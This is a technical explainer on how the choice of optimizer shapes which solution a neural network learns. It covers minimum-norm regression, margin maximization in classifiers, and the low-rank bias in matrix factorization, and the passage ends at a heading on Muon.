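# Implicit biases of optimizers and the mechanisms neural networks learn

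## What does the loss leave undecided?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. It does this by lowering the loss, which measures the error on those examples. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, summed over the examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights.

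Networks in practical use often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights reach the same low loss. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that most of these settings do badly on data from outside the training set, yet gradient-based training tends to end at settings that do well. The loss cannot explain this, because it is the same for all of them. Implicit bias is the optimizer's systematic tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. It is called implicit because it comes from the update rule, whereas explicit regularization adds a penalty to the loss, for instance on large weights.

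### The update rules

Write $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss at that point, and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. Gradient descent moves each weight downhill in proportion to its slope:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same formula but computes $g_t$ from a small random batch of the examples, which makes each step cheap and noisy. Momentum carries over a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step:

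$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t + \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Sign descent discards the size of the slopes and keeps only their signs:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

Every weight with a nonzero slope then moves by exactly $\eta$, however steep or shallow that slope is.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, sits between momentum and sign descent. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Each step moves both averages a fraction of the way towards the newest value:

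$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Both averages start at zero and so come out too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, and then updates

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Kingma and Ba suggested $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so Adam's first update is sign descent, up to $\varepsilon$. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also changes the update where $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ falls far below $\varepsilon$. There the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, so Adam's steps become proportional to the averaged gradient.

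The newest of these rules, Muon, comes from Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024). It works on whole matrices of weights, and it is gaining ground in the pretraining of large language models, according to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$, Muon accumulates momentum, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, and considers the singular value decomposition $M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$. This decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions, each with a strength (its singular value) listed in $\Sigma$. Muon drops the strengths:

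$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

With an exact $UV^\top$, a direction in which the accumulated gradient is a hundred times weaker than in another would thus get a step of the same size. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$, typically with five rounds of a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) stresses that directions with very small singular values never get a full-size step. Embeddings, biases and other weights that do not form a hidden layer's matrix are usually trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

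All of these rules go downhill. They differ in what counts as a short step. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, made this precise by writing several optimizers, with their running averages switched off, as steepest descent: choose the change $\Delta w$ that minimizes

$$g^\top \Delta w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta w\|^2$$

The first term rewards a drop in the loss, the second penalizes long steps, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm, a way of measuring length. The solution is gradient descent under the ordinary Euclidean norm. Under the max-norm, which counts only the largest entry, it is sign descent, which is Adam without its averages. Under the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch a vector, it is $UV^\top$, the direction Muon approximates.

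### One equation, two weights

The smallest case in which the choice of rule matters has two weights and one training example. The input is (1, 2), the correct answer is 5, and the model's output is $w_1 + 2w_2$. The loss is $\tfrac12 (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, including at (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The gradient is $r\cdot(1, 2)$, where $r = w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$ is the current error.

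Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10), so the first step leads to (0.5, 1). The next two lead to (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the error, and the weights converge to (1, 2).

Gradient descent reaches that point because it moves the weights along a single line. Each weight affects the output in proportion to the input it multiplies, so every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), which meets the line of solutions exactly once. With more examples, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of the data, the set of all such sums.

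The solution in the span, (1, 2), is the shortest one. Any other solution is (1, 2) plus a vector $d$ that leaves the output on the training example unchanged, so $d$ is a multiple of (2, −1) and perpendicular to (1, 2). By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the other solution is $5 + \|d\|^2$, which is more than 5. Gradient descent doesn't penalize large weights. Its solution is small because of where the weights start and the directions in which the training data can move them.

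The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. At (2, −1) the output is also 0, so the gradients are the same as before, and gradient descent follows a parallel path to (3, 1). In general, it ends at the solution nearest to its start. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, note that for linear models with squared loss, step size and batch size don't change this, provided training reaches zero loss, and that momentum doesn't either if the weights start at zero.

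Sign descent leaves the span on its first step. Both slopes are negative at the start, so both weights rise by the same amount at each step until their common value $s$ satisfies $3s = 5$, which puts the end point at (5/3, 5/3). A fixed step of 1/3 reaches it exactly after five steps, but most other fixed steps overshoot and oscillate around the solution, so in general the step has to shrink. The end point is the solution with the smallest max-norm, because if neither weight exceeds $s$ in absolute value, then $w_1 + 2w_2$ cannot exceed $3s$, and so $s$ must be at least 5/3.

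Adam reaches the same solution. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves this for Adam and the related methods AdaGrad and RMSProp, whenever the data admit a solution whose weights are all equal in size and each have the sign of their first update. A single training example always admits such a solution. The proof omits $\varepsilon$. Muon would instead reach the same solution as gradient descent here, because a single row of weights has only one singular direction, so Muon just rescales the gradient to unit length.

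Coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the steepest slope, is steepest descent in another norm, the sum of the absolute values. In this example it moves only $w_2$.

| Rule | End point | Euclidean norm | Max-norm | Sum of absolute values | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent, Adam | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
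| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The three rules agree on the training example but give three different predictions on the new input (1, 0), where the output is $w_1$. The training data give no reason to favour any of them.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for judging optimizers mostly by speed, a habit they trace to convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. The criticism applies even to convex problems. The two-weight loss is convex, but the update rules still reach different solutions because its minima form a line.

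Unlike in this example, steepest descent on squared loss does not always find the smallest solution in the norm that defines the descent rule, even when the problem is only slightly larger. Gunasekar and colleagues tried steepest descent in the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm on two examples with three weights. The end point depended on the step size, and even in the limit of infinitely small steps it was not the solution of smallest norm. For classification, a related result does hold, but it concerns the margin by which a classifier gets its training examples right.

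An implicit bias also does not have to amount to minimizing a function of the weights. Researchers have often looked for a function that gradient descent always minimizes among the zero-loss solutions. One exists in the linear case, but Vardi reports a proof that no non-trivial one exists for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, when training starts at zero. The Euclidean norm still describes the neuron's bias approximately, because the weights end up at most twice as long as the shortest zero-loss solution.

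### New inputs, inner workings, rotated axes

The most familiar thing that equal loss leaves undecided is how a model predicts on new inputs, where two models with the same loss can differ by any amount. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem to show this. Each example has one feature equal to its label (+1 or −1), two features that are always 1, and some features that appear in no other example (one if the label is +1, five if it is −1). Gradient descent and the adaptive methods both fit the training set exactly. The adaptive methods give every relevant weight the same size, so on a new example the two constant features outweigh the informative one, and the model always predicts +1. The solution of smallest Euclidean norm makes no errors, as long as there are more than a third as many positive training examples as negative ones. The case is contrived, and they say they chose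 it to illustrate extreme behaviour.

Two networks with equal loss can also differ in mechanism, the internal computation by which a network produces its outputs. Suppose the task is to output the absolute value of a number $x$, and the network has some ReLU units plus a direct connection from input to output. One solution adds the positive part of $x$ to the positive part of $-x$. Another doubles the positive part of $x$ and subtracts $x$, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 for $x = 3$ and 0 + 3 = 3 for $x = -3$. The two networks agree on every input, so no test set can distinguish them. But removing the direct connection breaks the second network and has no effect on the first. A claim that an optimizer affects mechanism therefore needs evidence from inside the network, because test scores, whether different or identical, cannot establish or refute it.

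The loss also doesn't distinguish between networks that carry out the same computation in different coordinates. Suppose one layer turns its input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $h = Ax$, and the next layer computes $Bh$, with nothing in between. For any rotation $R$, replacing $A$ by $RA$ and $B$ by $BR^\top$ leaves the output unchanged, because $BR^\top R A x = BAx$. The loss is therefore the same, and so is every intermediate step up to a rotation. But the rotation changes what each internal number represents. One number might represent an object's size and another its colour before a 45-degree rotation that makes each a blend of both. The two networks then look quite different to someone who inspects them one internal number at a time.

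Gradient descent follows the same path however the weight axes are rotated, but the path of sign descent depends on them. In the two-weight example, suppose the axes are rotated so that the training input (1, 2) becomes $(\sqrt5, 0)$. The loss then has no slope along the second weight, which stays at zero. Sign descent moves only the first weight and ends at the point that is (1, 2) in the original axes. Its prediction for the new input changes from 1.67 to 1, although the problem is the same.

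### What is it there for?

In the two-weight model, the loss explains why $w_1 + 2w_2$ equals 5, since any other total would give a higher loss. It doesn't explain why $w_1$ is 1 rather than 5/3. That follows from the starting point and from a rule that moves each weight in proportion to its input. A feature of a trained network therefore can't always be explained by its usefulness for the task. Biologists face a similar problem when they explain an organ by its function. The explanation works for an adaptation, which is present because it contributed to success under selection, but not for an incidental trait, which is present for some other reason. The value $w_1 = 1$ fits neither category comfortably. Its loss is no lower than that of 5/3, but it isn't an accident either, since gradient descent from zero produces it every time. Whether such features need a category of their own depends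 on how far the optimizer's influence extends beyond toy equations, into the mechanisms of networks that perform real tasks.

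## Which perfect classifier does gradient descent approach?

Training the two-weight model ended once its output matched a target number, but a classifier's output only needs to have the correct sign. Suppose each training example $x$ has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and a linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its score on the example is $s = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The usual loss is the logistic loss, the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s})$ over the examples. When the scores are large, it is almost equal to the exponential loss, the sum of $e^{-s}$, which is easier to calculate with.

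Neither loss ever reaches zero. The data are linearly separable if some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so on separable data the loss has no minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights for as long as it runs. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights. Usually infinitely many directions fit the training set perfectly, and the loss tends to zero as the weights grow along any of them.

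Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. It is the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, that is, the largest value of the smallest score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. Geometrically, this classifier keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Support vector machines, an older method, compute the same classifier on purpose. In gradient descent nobody asks for it. The theorem describes the weights after $t$ steps as

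$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set, and in the exceptional cases grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The theorem requires separable data, a step size below a fixed bound, and a smoothly decreasing loss with an exponential tail, which the logistic loss has. It holds from any starting point. In the regression example, a start at (2, −1) changed the end point for good, but here the weights grow without limit and any finite start becomes negligible beside them.

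### Two examples

Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 2) and (4, 4), both labeled +1. The shortest weight vector that gives (1, 2) a score of 1 is (0.2, 0.4). It gives (4, 4) a score of 2.4, which is above the required minimum of 1, so $\hat w$ is (0.2, 0.4) and the limit direction is that of (1, 2). Only (1, 2) scores exactly 1, so it is the only support vector. In the limit, the classifier gives a new point (−3, 2) a score proportional to −3 + 4 = 1 and labels it positive.

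The example (4, 4) drops out because of the shape of the loss. With the exponential loss, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$e^{-s_1}\,(1,2) + e^{-s_2}\,(4,4)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of (1, 2) and (4, 4). At zero weights both factors equal 1, and the first step goes along (5, 6). At weights of (1, 2) the scores are 5 and 12, so the factor on (1, 2) is already $e^7$, or about 1,100 times, the factor on (4, 4). At weights of (2, 4) it is more than a million times as large.

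The example is small enough to solve completely. Weights that start at zero always have the form $A\,(1,2) + B\,(4,4)$. With infinitesimal steps, $A$ grows at the rate $e^{-s_1}$ and $B$ at the rate $e^{-s_2}$, which gives

$$\frac{dB}{dA} = e^{-(7A+20B)}$$

In the solution, $A$ grows without bound but $B$ stays below $\tfrac{1}{20}\log\tfrac{27}{7} \approx 0.067$, so the example (4, 4) never contributes more than (0.27, 0.27) to the weights. In the table, training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

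| Training time | Loss | Weights | $w_2/w_1$ (limit: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | (1.81, 3.35) | 1.85 |
| $10^6$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | (3.19, 6.12) | 1.92 |
| $10^{12}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ | (5.96, 11.64) | 1.95 |

The loss falls by a factor of a billion between the top row and the bottom row, while the direction barely changes. The prediction for (−3, 2) settles early, however. Along (5, 6), that point has a negative score, whereas the limiting classifier gives it a positive one. The prediction therefore starts out different from its final value, even though both training examples are classified correctly from the first step. It flips when $w_2/w_1$ passes 1.5, when the loss has dropped from 2 to about 0.15.

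Soudry and colleagues' proof for general data follows the same idea. If the direction of the weights converges, the scores grow in proportion to one another, and the examples with the smallest scores come to dominate the gradient exponentially. The limit direction is then a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This condition and correct classification together characterize the maximum-margin solution. The harder part is showing that the direction converges and that the neglected terms stay small. The distance to the limit direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost every data set, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$.

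### What the loss rewards

On the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ the squared loss was exactly zero everywhere, so it could not favour any point. Perfect classifiers are a different case, because at any finite size they do have different losses. If $m$ is the number of examples, $R$ the norm of the weights and $\gamma$ the margin in that norm, the smallest score is $R\gamma$, and the exponential loss satisfies

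$$e^{-R\gamma} \;\le\; \text{loss} \;\le\; m\,e^{-R\gamma}$$

As the norm grows, the exponent soon outweighs the factor $m$. The preference for wide margins therefore comes from the loss itself, because among classifiers with the same, sufficiently large norm, a larger margin means a lower loss.

The loss does not determine which classifiers count as having the same size. On the two training examples, at a Euclidean norm of 10, the loss is about $1.9\times10^{-10}$ along the direction (1, 2) and $6.1\times10^{-10}$ along (1, 1), so (1, 2) is better. At a max-norm of 10, the weights are (5, 10) and (10, 10), with losses of about $1.4\times10^{-11}$ and $9.4\times10^{-14}$, so (1, 1) is better by a factor of about 150. The loss function and the data are the same in both comparisons, but the better direction changes with the norm, which comes from the optimizer.

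Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, on separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest margin in that norm, whatever the starting point, as long as the step sizes stay below a bound. To see why this holds for infinitesimal steps, let $\gamma^*$ be the largest possible margin, and let $u$ be weights of norm 1 that attain it. Moving along $u$ raises every score at a rate of at least $\gamma^*$, so it lowers the loss at a rate of at least $\gamma^*$ times the loss. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast per unit of distance, because it moves in the steepest direction. So $-\log(\text{loss})$ rises by at least $\gamma^*$ for every unit travelled, while the norm of the weights rises by at most one unit. The smallest score is never below $-\log(\text{loss})$, and the ratio of the smallest score to the norm cannot exceed $\gamma^*$, so that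 ratio must approach $\gamma^*$.

This result is cleaner than the one for squared loss, where steepest descent may not reach the smallest solution in its own norm. On the two examples, sign descent approaches (1, 1) and gives the new point (−3, 2) a negative score, while coordinate descent approaches (0, 1) and gives it a positive score. Gradient descent and sign descent can therefore classify a new point differently even though both fit the same data perfectly and their losses tend to zero.

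An optimizer isn't necessary to get these classifiers. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues, who minimized the loss over all weights up to a given norm and then let that limit grow. As it grows, the direction of the minimizer approaches the maximum-margin direction for that norm. With the Euclidean norm, minimizing the loss this way therefore leads to the same classifier as gradient descent. So the wide margin can't be credited to the optimizer alone, and (1, 2) can't be called the direction of lowest loss without naming a norm.

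Not every update rule corresponds to a fixed norm. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data, under mild conditions on the initialization and step size. Early gradients therefore affect the relative step sizes throughout training, and the limit direction can depend on where training began. Adam gradually discounts old gradients, and its margin depends on how one treats the small constant $\varepsilon$.

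### From linear classifiers to networks

The results for deep networks assume that the network is homogeneous of order $L$, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers has this property if it has no bias terms and no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. Scaling up the weights of such a network still leaves its classifications unchanged, so it makes sense to ask about the direction of the weights. The margin becomes the smallest score divided by the $L$-th power of the weights' norm.

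Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed what happens after the exponential loss, summed over the examples, has fallen below 1. Each term $e^{-s}$ is then below 1, so every score is positive and the network classifies all of the training data correctly. From that point on, with infinitesimal steps, a smoothed version of the Euclidean margin never decreases. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended this to steepest descent in any norm, with the smoothed margin

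$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{-\log(\text{loss})}{\|w\|^L}$$

The loss supplies the numerator and the optimizer's norm the denominator.

A rising margin might level off well below the maximum, so the theorems also describe the limit. The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem "make the norm as small as possible while every score is at least 1". A stationary point here is one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the counterpart of a zero gradient for problems with constraints. Lyu and Li proved this for the Euclidean norm, and Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that the direction converges. An earlier version of Tsilivis and colleagues' work guaranteed true KKT points only for norms whose square is smooth, which excluded sign descent and coordinate descent. The version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 covers both. *The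 Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the results to momentum methods, including Muon, and to Adam without $\varepsilon$, assuming that the step size decays and that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin.

A KKT point is the global maximum for a linear classifier, because the problem is convex, but it need not be for a network. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) constructed a data set on which a ReLU network with one hidden layer converges, with positive probability over its random start, to a KKT point that isn't even a local optimum. One neuron grows without limit while another never changes, so the unchanging neuron's share of the normalized weights shrinks to zero. Weights arbitrarily close to the limit would classify the data equally well with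 a smaller norm, but training doesn't reach them. Fully connected linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, do reach the global maximum at any depth. Gradient descent is therefore proven to maximize the margin for linear models and fully connected linear networks. For ReLU networks, the proven result is that a smoothed version of the margin doesn't fall and that the limit is stationary.

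Most large networks also violate homogeneity because they have skip connections. Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of such networks was not well understood. Gronich and Vardi cite later results for certain non-homogeneous networks, but their own theorem requires homogeneity.

### Finite training and conflicting labels

A rate of $1/\log t$ is so slow that the limit may never matter in practice, because halving the remaining distance requires squaring the number of steps. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a constant step size. After 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), the normalized margin was only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below $10^{-800}$, far smaller than the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic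 can represent. Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2019) that such aggressive step sizes improve the rate to $\log t/\sqrt t$ for linear models with exponential loss.

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs. The pattern resembled the linear theory:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
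|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident everywhere, including on the images it gets wrong, and confident mistakes increase the loss more. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest would have selected the least accurate classifier in the table. Nearly all of the improvement in error came before epoch 400, and the last 2,000 epochs reduced the error by 0.02 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show that the margin caused the improvement.

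Tsilivis and colleagues tested that link directly. They trained wide networks on labels generated by a smaller, sparse network, a task that should suit coordinate descent because its norm favours sparse weights. Each optimizer ended with the largest margin in its own norm. But test accuracy hardly improved when they trained with gradient descent to perfect training accuracy and then switched to coordinate descent. Using coordinate descent from the beginning gave much better test accuracy. They concluded that larger margins alone are unlikely to account for large gains in this setting, and that the early phase of training matters.

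The initial weights also matter in that early phase. Vardi describes an analysis of diagonal linear networks, whose hidden layers only rescale each input separately. If training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$, large enough initial weights lead to a Euclidean bias instead of the sparse one that holds in the limit. But he also cites a proof by Shamir that a linear classifier can generalize well long before it nears the limit, because it already has a good margin on most of the examples.

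All of this assumes the model can fit the data perfectly. Suppose the input (1, 2) occurs four times, three times with the label +1 and once with −1. The logistic loss is lowest where the model assigns +1 a probability of 3/4, which requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. Increasing this sum further would raise the loss, so the weights stop growing. As in regression, the solutions form a line, and the end point depends on the starting point. If further examples with conflicting labels fix the remaining direction, the loss has a single minimum, and every optimizer that reaches it produces the same classifier. Ordinary text contains many such conflicts, because the same few words continue differently in different documents.

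## Why does gradient descent from a small start favour low rank?

In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero reached the shortest solution because the output was linear in the weights. A two-layer network multiplies its weights together, and gradient descent then favours a different kind of solution. The simplest case is matrix factorization, a two-layer network without nonlinearities that represents a matrix $W$ as a product $UV^\top$ and trains $U$ and $V$ instead of $W$. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the product can equal any matrix $W$, so factoring changes the path that training takes but not what the model can express.

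Researchers often study this bias towards low rank in matrix completion, which means filling in a table, such as viewers' ratings of films, from a few known entries. Many completed tables fit the known entries exactly, and they can differ in rank, the number of nonzero singular values. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. Gradient descent on the table's factors, with small steps and a start near zero, tends to find tables of low rank even when nothing in the loss or the architecture limits the rank.

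### How one mode grows

Suppose that every entry of the target matrix is known, and that the factors start out aligned with its singular directions. Each direction, or mode, then trains independently. Let $u$ and $v$ be a mode's strengths in the two factors, $w = uv$ its strength in the product, and $\sigma$ the target's singular value. The loss for this mode is $\tfrac12(\sigma - uv)^2$, and with infinitesimal steps gradient descent gives

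$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(\sigma - w), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(\sigma - w)$$

By the product rule, $w$ grows at the rate $(u^2+v^2)(\sigma-w)$. The difference $u^2 - v^2$ never changes, because both squares grow at the same rate, $2uv(\sigma - w)$. If the mode starts balanced, with $u = v$, it therefore stays balanced, and $u^2+v^2 = 2w$. The growth law is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,(\sigma - w)$$

The factor $w$ on the right is the effect of the second layer. Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, so a mode that is nearly absent hardly grows at all. While $w$ is small it grows like $e^{2\sigma t}$, which puts the target strength in the exponent. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the full solution for a start at $w_0$:

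$$w(t) = \frac{\sigma}{1 + (\sigma/w_0 - 1)\,e^{-2\sigma t}}$$

Suppose two modes with targets 4 and 1 both start at 0.001. The large one reaches half its target at $t = 1.04$, when the small one is at 0.008. At $t = 2$ the large mode has essentially reached its target and the small one is still at 0.05, so stopping there yields a matrix of nearly rank one. Effective rank quantifies how close the matrix is to rank one. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) defines it by dividing the singular values by their sum, computing the entropy of the resulting fractions and taking the exponential of that entropy. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and the result approaches 1 as one of them comes to dominate.

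| Time | Gradient descent, target 4 | Gradient descent, target 1 | Effective rank | Sign descent, target 4 | Sign descent, target 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 4 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 4 | 1 | 1.65 |
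| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 1.63 | 4 | 1 | 1.65 |

Sign descent on $u$ and $v$ removes the ordering. Both factors of both modes rise at a constant rate of 1, so $w = (\sqrt{0.001}+t)^2$ for each mode until it reaches its target. That happens at about $t = 0.97$ for target 1 and $t = 1.97$ for target 4. Until the small mode is finished the two are exactly equal, and the effective rank never drops below its final value. (The two rules measure time in different units, so the table says nothing about which is faster.)

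Both rules end at the same matrix here because the data specify every entry. The order of learning matters if training stops early or if some entries are missing. With missing entries, the leading modes may fit all the known entries before the other modes have grown, leaving no error to make them grow.

The smaller the start, the more sharply the two modes separate. When the large mode has reached 99% of its target, the small one is at 0.0001 if both started at a millionth, at 0.02 if they started at 0.001, and at 0.47 if they started at 0.1, so a start at 0.1 hardly separates them.

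Depth sharpens the ordering further. For $L$ balanced layers, according to Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, the law becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L\,w^{2-2/L}\,(\sigma - w)$$

With two layers, a small mode's percentage growth rate is constant. With three or more, that rate rises with the mode's size, so a mode that gets ahead widens its lead faster and faster. Li and colleagues conclude that deeper factorizations don't need to start as close to zero to show the low-rank bias, which makes the bias more likely at the initialization scales people use in practice.

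### Nuclear norm or rank?

The growth law covers fully known matrices. In matrix completion, many solutions fit the known entries, and Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The conjecture assumes that the factors are full-sized, the steps are small enough and the start approaches zero, and they proved it in a special case. It was plausible because gradient descent favours short weight vectors in linear regression. For balanced factors $u^2 + v^2 = 2w$, so the squared Euclidean length of all the factor weights is exactly twice the nuclear norm of the product, and favouring short weight vectors would mean favouring a small nuclear norm. Minimizing the nuclear norm was also already a standard way to recover low-rank matrices.

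In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora and colleagues challenged the conjecture. They found that the proof of the special case extends to factorizations of any depth, with the nuclear norm still the quantity minimized. But in their experiments deeper factorizations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately, whereas depth should make no difference if the nuclear norm fully described the bias. Factorization also consistently did better than explicit nuclear-norm minimization. Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm would describe the bias.

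Razin and Cohen proved this with a table of four entries, three of them known:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any value of $x$ gives zero loss. The determinant is always −1, so the two singular values multiply to 1 and the rank is always 2. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{x^2+4}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, where both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is at its maximum of 2. As $|x|$ grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, so the effective rank falls towards 1 even though the nuclear norm increases.

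The outcome of gradient descent depends on the sign of the determinant of $UV^\top$, which never changes if the steps are infinitesimal and the layers are balanced. Every exact solution has determinant −1, so if the determinant starts out positive, training can fit the known entries more and more closely but never exactly. If the bottom-right entry is currently $e$, the determinant is $xe$ minus a number close to 1, so it is positive only if $|x|$ is larger than roughly $1/|e|$. At a loss of 0.00005, no known entry can be off by more than 0.01, so $|x|$ must be above 98. As the loss goes to zero, $|x|$ goes to infinity and the effective rank goes to 1.

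Switching to another norm doesn't help, because every norm of the matrix grows at least in proportion to $|x|$ once $|x|$ is large. Minimizing a norm would therefore confine $x$ to some bounded interval, but gradient descent leaves every bounded interval. The same is true of quasi-norms, which satisfy a weaker triangle inequality. This single data set therefore rules out the possibility that each architecture with two or more layers minimizes its own norm that hasn't been found yet.

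The theorem requires the determinant to be positive at the start, which happens with probability one half for common random starts. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved only for two layers started at a small multiple of the identity matrix and otherwise checked by experiment. A similar result holds if the known 0 in the example is replaced by a small nonzero number $\epsilon$. The bound on $x$ is then finite but still of order $1/|\epsilon|$, so for any given norm one can choose $\epsilon$ to make the learned solution as far from minimal as one likes.

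This did not refute the 2017 conjecture, which only covers cases where the learned matrix converges, because here it diverges. Li and colleagues found a counterexample to the conjecture and proposed describing the bias by a procedure, greedy low-rank learning, instead of a norm. The procedure starts with a rank-one matrix and runs gradient descent until it converges. If the loss could still be lower, it adds one tiny column to the factor, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and continues with rank two, and so on until it reaches a minimum. For two-layer factorization, Li and colleagues argue that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, from an infinitesimal start, generically follows the same path. They support this partly with proofs under assumptions (for instance, that the best new direction is unique at each stage) and partly with experiments. For deeper factorizations,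 they proved a corresponding result only for the early phase of training, from a start proportional to the identity.

In the two-mode example, the procedure first stops at strengths (4, 0). Both factors of the small mode are zero there, so their gradients are also zero, although the loss is not at its minimum. This point is a saddle point, since any slight nudge to the small mode will grow. Ordinary gradient descent from a small start passes close to it and slows down, producing a plateau in the loss curve.

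The best current description of this bias is that gradient descent moves through matrices of increasing rank until it fits the data. This is a greedy heuristic, so it may not find the solution of lowest rank.

### Muon learns the modes together

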